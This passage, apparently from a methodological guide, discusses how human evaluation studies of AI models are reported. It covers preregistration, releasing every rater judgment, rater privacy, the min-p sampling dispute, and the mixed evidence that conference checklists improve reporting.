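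A plan limits how much researchers can adjust the analysis to suit the result. Someone who runs five independent tests on two models that don't differ has a 23% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05. Different analyses of the same judgments overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower, but still above 5%. For a study like Wen and colleagues', the plan should specify the main comparison, the strata and their weights, the rules for excluding raters and the treatment of "unsure" answers. It should also specify when data collection will stop, because adding raters until a result becomes significant raises the chance of a false positive, as running extra tests does.

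Researchers who preregister can still depart from the plan or explore the data, as long as they say which analyses they added later. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad design. Kirchner and colleagues could have registered their pilot study in full, and its raters would still have seen the training rounds in order. There seems to be no direct evidence on how much preregistration improves human studies of AI models. But it takes little extra work, because researchers have to write the methods section anyway, so it can be worth doing without strong evidence.

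### Releasing every judgment

Readers need a file with one row per judgment, because they can't use a summary table to fit a mixed model, leave out one rater or look for fatigue. Each row should contain the rater code, question code, model, output, gold label, verdict, any confidence rating, and the output's place in the rater's sequence. The file should also contain the sampling weights and any excluded judgments, marked as excluded. Without rater codes, readers can recalculate the averages but can't test how much the result depends on a few people.

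Readers have already used published ratings to find problems in one prominent paper. Min-p is a rule for choosing each next word when a language model writes. Its developers reported that people "consistently" scored text produced with min-p higher than text produced with an older rule, top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined the ratings and found that people had also scored a third method, basic sampling. The min-p paper had left out those scores, a third of the total, without explanation. Its significance test had also pooled all the settings, so it could show that min-p did better on average but not that it did so consistently.

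Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing min-p with each of the other methods on quality and diversity at three settings. Five gave p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the developers ran a second human study, the released data again showed a mistake in the reported results, where an average score printed as 7.80 should apparently have been 5.80.

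Readers can also use these numbers to check the critics' claim that min-p is "largely indistinguishable" from the other methods. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. Several of the differences were tiny, and the comparisons aren't independent because the same 53 people supplied all the ratings, but the results suggest that min-p may have had a small advantage in at least some settings. The two papers' conclusions, "consistently better" and "no better", both leave out this possibility, so readers need the numbers to see it.

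Replacing names with codes is not always enough to protect raters. If ten students from one department took part, a classmate might recognise one from their age, gender and native language. Written comments can reveal even more, and a worker's public account number on a crowdsourcing site identifies them just as a name would. HEDS has a question about whether the responses contain personal data as European law defines it, and how the researchers handled it. Coded data remain personal data for researchers who keep the list linking codes to names.

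Researchers can reduce the risk by creating new random codes for each study, deleting the list that links codes to raters once they no longer need it, and leaving out exact times and free-text comments. They can also publish the raters' backgrounds as totals instead of attaching them to individual codes. This prevents some useful analyses, such as whether older raters were easier to mislead, but it doesn't affect the tests in this reference. Raters must agree to the release beforehand, so the consent form needs to mention it. If the details are too sensitive to publish, researchers can share the full file with others who agree not to identify anyone.

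The models' outputs may be harder to share than the judgments because a company may not allow it. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* advises researchers who can't share outputs to report this as a major limitation. These researchers can usually still release the verdicts and codes.

### Cost, speed and unchecked answers

Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created HEDS, say that completing it takes "substantial" work. Belz and Thomson reply that it takes much less time after the first attempt, and that the new online tool produces a ready-to-publish appendix. The minimum report is far shorter than HEDS, and anyone who has run a study properly already has the information. Preparing judgments for release takes more work, but is easier when the study ends than years later.

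AI developers may also object that a new model will be out before the report is finished. Mei and colleagues accept that teams may reasonably put speed first, but argue that these teams should say openly what they left out. Much of the report doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can write it in advance and reuse it for the next release. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, provides sentences with blanks for the total number of questions, how the developers chose any subset, the number of experts and the likely biases in how they were recruited. A company could fill these in on the day it publishes a model.

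Mei and colleagues note that researchers complete checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely audit them, which is the most serious objection to checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of reviewers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019 said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper. For many of the questions, papers with a "yes" answer were more likely to be accepted. This doesn't prove that the answers influenced reviewers, but it gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt.

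The evidence that checklists change practice is mixed. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that after NLP conferences introduced a checklist, reporting was higher on eight of ten items than in 50 papers from 2018, but it may have improved little over the following year. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the later figures come from authors' answers about their own papers, while the 2018 figures come from researchers who read the papers.

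Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoided that problem by having language models check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven details, including open code, open data and the hardware used. The share of experimental papers with at least five of these details rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024, but the improvement had begun before the conferences introduced checklists. Four of the five conferences now have a checklist. Across those four conferences and the seven details, the paper's figures show a better yearly trend after the checklist in 12 of the 28 combinations and a worse one in 16.

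Some of the slower trends can be explained without blaming the checklist. By 2024, 91% of papers used open data, which left little room for growth, and one conference had its checklist for only the last two years of the study. The description of hardware improved faster after the checklist at all four conferences, and at NeurIPS its growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. A checklist may therefore work best for simple facts that authors know but wouldn't think to mention. The number of excluded raters and the number of judgments per output are such facts, but none of the seven details concerned raters, so it is uncertain whether a checklist would improve reporting in human studies in the same way.

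Language models could also make audits less work. Coakley and colleagues checked their automatic results by hand on 160 papers, and a conference could use a similar method to find submissions that don't report their exclusions or stratum shares. A program that reads only the paper can't check whether the reported numbers are true. If researchers release the judgments, a reviewer or another program could recalculate the main result before acceptance, which would probably have caught the missing scores in the min-p study.
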